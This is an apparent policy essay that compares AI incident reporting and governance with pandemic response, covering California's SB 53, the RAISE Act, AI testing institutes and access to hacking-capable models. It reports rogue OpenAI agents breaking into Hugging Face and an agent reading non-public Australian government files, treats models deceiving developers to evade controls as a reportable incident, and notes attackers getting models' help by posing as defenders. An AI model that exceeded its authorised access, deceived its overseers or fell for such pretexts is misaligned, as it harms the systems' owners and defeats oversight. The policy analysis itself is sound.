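California's reporting deadlines apply to only four kinds of incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and any death or injury that results from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or tampering with them. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The only incident it must report without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

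*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met this threshold. The International Health Regulations set a much lower threshold, requiring governments to report any outbreak that is unexpected and could spread abroad, regardless of how many people have died. A similar rule for AI would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The EU's wording also seems broader than California's, because it includes serious breaches that injure nobody. New York has a shorter deadline, but this may not help much because the state uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

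According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen its law by requiring developers to watch for serious incidents during training and testing, including models that get past another company's security. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

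California gives some protection to developers that report incidents. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. But the financial incentive to report is weak. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's yearly revenue. It can impose the same fine on a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so an honest report may give officials evidence of another violation. The law promises no leniency to developers that report. The European Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

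American aviation offers a better model. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or crashes.

That much leniency may be wrong for AI developers. A country with an outbreak is usually its first victim, whereas a developer usually causes an incident that harms others. It would be fairer to penalize honest mistakes lightly when developers report them promptly, and to fine concealment far more heavily.

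Other people also need somewhere to report incidents. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and told law enforcement before it knew which model was responsible. California lets members of the public report incidents, but officials only have to review the reports that developers send. Employees need protection when they report, because they may know about an accident that their company prefers to hide. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. California protects employees who report serious dangers from AI. The RAISE Act has no such protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

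None of these laws protects a country that reports an incident. A government that admitted one of its companies had lost control of a system would reveal how advanced the system was, and might face demands to shut it down. The United States and China would each need some assurance about these risks before using their new incident channel to report their own incidents.

### Who should be in charge

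Soldiers took over much of the Ebola response in Sierra Leone largely because governments had funded the army for years and neglected the health ministry. People who want security agencies to lead on AI can argue that only those agencies have the secure networks, vetted staff and round-the-clock operations to deal with an attack that develops in hours. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend. Even lawmakers who favour civilian regulation worry about speed. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois AI laws say that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. They asked AI companies to agree among themselves on how fast to proceed, with independent checks.

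Civilian agencies can act fast too, though the argument about speed is serious. In March 2019 China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day after its second fatal crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. Both already had the power to do so. But the American regulator had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification, so emergency powers don't make up for weak inspection. In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intruder and OpenAI worked out whose agents were involved. Any agency, civilian or security, would have been slower unless it had people inside OpenAI or a right to its records.

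The main government bodies that test AI systems are civilian, but two of them have dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute stayed in the science ministry and still studies loss of control. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's tasks include assessing the security risks of foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

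The British change narrowed the institute's work to threats that security officials would recognise. The American change probably matters more, because it added American industry to what the institute is supposed to protect. Both changes are mild compared with what happened in Sierra Leone, because neither government handed its institute to a defence ministry.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China has led AI companies and their supporters to replace established safety engineering, including the methods that armed forces use, with vaguer tests that let them deploy AI sooner. Military and civilian standards influence each other, so a lower standard for a weapon could later weaken the standard for a power station.

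Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent nuclear risk analysis. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, roughly the risk they accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

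Khlaaf and Myers West are right that no government has set a comparable limit for AI. But Starr did his work during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not always destroy safety standards. His method would also be hard to apply to a loss of control over AI. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of thousands of pumps, but there are no comparable records of AI systems escaping. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe the worst AI risks as speculative, a view that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

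Security agencies also have an interest in AI that they never had in Ebola, because armed forces want to use it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency eager to use a model is poorly placed to judge whether to delay it. Security agencies are well suited to protecting models from theft and tracing attackers, but a civilian regulator with its own emergency powers should probably decide whether a model is safe to release. That regulator would need its staff and money before an emergency.

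### Who may use the strongest hacking tools

Rich governments ordered most of the early COVID-19 vaccines for their own populations, and poorer countries had to wait. AI developers now ration the tools that could protect organisations against AI-assisted hacking. CNA's July 2026 report *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cyber security questions to an older model, and how OpenAI had designed GPT-5.6 Sol to block such work. In September Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

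Hugging Face ran into these limits while investigating the attack. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse the attackers' commands, but the leading commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords left the company's systems. Clément Delangue, a co-founder, told the Security Council in September that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than American ones.

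This is weaker evidence against restrictions than it sounds. Other AI tools had already flagged the attack when the Chinese model helped reconstruct what the attackers had done. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue went further on social media, asking that defenders everywhere have powerful models without restrictions, but his company makes its money from open models.

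The case for restricting AI hacking tools is much stronger than the case for keeping surplus vaccines. Nobody can turn a vaccine into a weapon, but a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's network can help someone repair it or break in. CNA reports that in recent attacks, hackers got models to help by pretending to do defensive work. Governments kept vaccines because there were too few. Developers restrict hacking tools mainly because they are dangerous, and scarcity is less of a problem because a developer can give another thousand defenders access without taking it from anyone else. The closer comparison is with a dangerous virus, which a responsible laboratory sends only to laboratories that can handle it safely.

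But knowing why it lacks access does not make a hospital in Kenya safer. Restrictions also stop working once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this puts defenders at a disadvantage, which he expects to grow as open models improve. Limits on customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU reports that OpenAI itself was running the agents, with reduced safeguards because it thought they were isolated.

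Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst quoted in the same Reuters report, wanted developers to control who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone. OpenAI already had a trusted access programme, but added Hugging Face only after the attack. COVAX had a similar timing problem, because rich countries had signed their contracts before it could. Developers could approve hospitals, electricity companies and national cyber security teams in advance, including those in poor countries. They should publish the criteria so that outsiders can check whether they are favouring good customers.

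### What other countries would get

Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not get, and governments settled the dispute only by promising something in return. On AI, countries without large developers have so far received mostly advice and invitations to meetings. Kratsios wants international bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own capacity. Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The UN's scientific panel will give every government the same information, but none of this gives a country anything it can claim in an emergency.

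In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and read files that were not public. California can pass its incident reports to state officials, the legislature and the US federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments, even when the incident happened in their country. Australia's experience suggests that governments would do better to ask first for prompt warnings when an agent has entered their systems, help with repairing the damage, and approved access to defensive tools. In a fair exchange, they might agree to report incidents on their own territory and refuse to host developers trying to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

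Most countries without large AI developers have less bargaining power than Indonesia had when scientists needed its samples. They can offer sites and electricity for data centres, minerals for chips, customers, and records of how AI agents behaved on their networks. Many other countries can offer the same things, so a single government that refused to provide them would achieve little. A group of countries acting together might achieve more, as the African states have tried to do in the talks on sharing pathogens.

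The benefits of AI are also harder to share safely than vaccines. Giving every country full use of the most capable models would help their economies but would also put dangerous abilities in more hands. Sharing warnings and defensive help doesn't have this drawback.

Chinese open models complicate the bargain in which governments accept American conditions in return for access to American AI. According to CNA, Beijing presents its models as an alternative to American systems, and Chinese state media accuse Washington of trying to build an "AI Iron Curtain". A government that can download a capable model for free gains less from American access and has less reason to accept the conditions. The free alternative makes it better off as a customer but gives it no influence over how American or Chinese companies test their most advanced systems.

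### Which duties and budgets would survive a quiet year

Funding for epidemics rose with fear and fell soon after outbreaks ended, while legal duties and programmes with their own income lasted longer. The AI reporting laws in Europe, California and New York will stay in force unless lawmakers repeal them. A 2026 Illinois law requires independent safety audits, which gives auditors a commercial reason to defend it, much as doctors and patient groups defended PEPFAR.

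New York has also found a regular source of funding. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will pay a share of the state's cost of administering their disclosures. Vaccine companies make similar yearly payments under WHO's influenza framework and have kept paying in years without a pandemic. A regulator funded by fees from a few companies may become reluctant to upset them, but that risk is smaller if the law sets the fee and the companies cannot withhold it.

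The institutes that test AI systems are more exposed. The British government has put its institute's funding at £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, a twentieth of the maximum value of each of the Defense Department's AI contracts. The two governments changed their institutes' purposes in 2025 without asking their legislatures, and later governments could do the same. The word "security" may have helped the British institute keep its money, since many governments were raising defence budgets, but the same label did not protect the climate work that the Pentagon dropped. The companies' own pauses and the accord they signed at the White House have no legal force and depend most on the present alarm.

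The state laws also face a political threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under SB 53, California can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is about as strict. That would preserve the reporting duty under federal rules, provided Congress or a federal agency wrote such a standard.

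A law can also stay in force but gradually stop covering the right systems. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that reached the same abilities with less computation than that would not be covered. From January 2027 the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between reviews.

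Epidemics end, but AI systems keep becoming more capable. AI incidents may therefore happen often enough to hold legislators' attention, or so often that people get used to them, as they have to thefts of personal data. A fee that rose with developers' spending on training would give regulators more money as the systems became more powerful, even in years without incidents.
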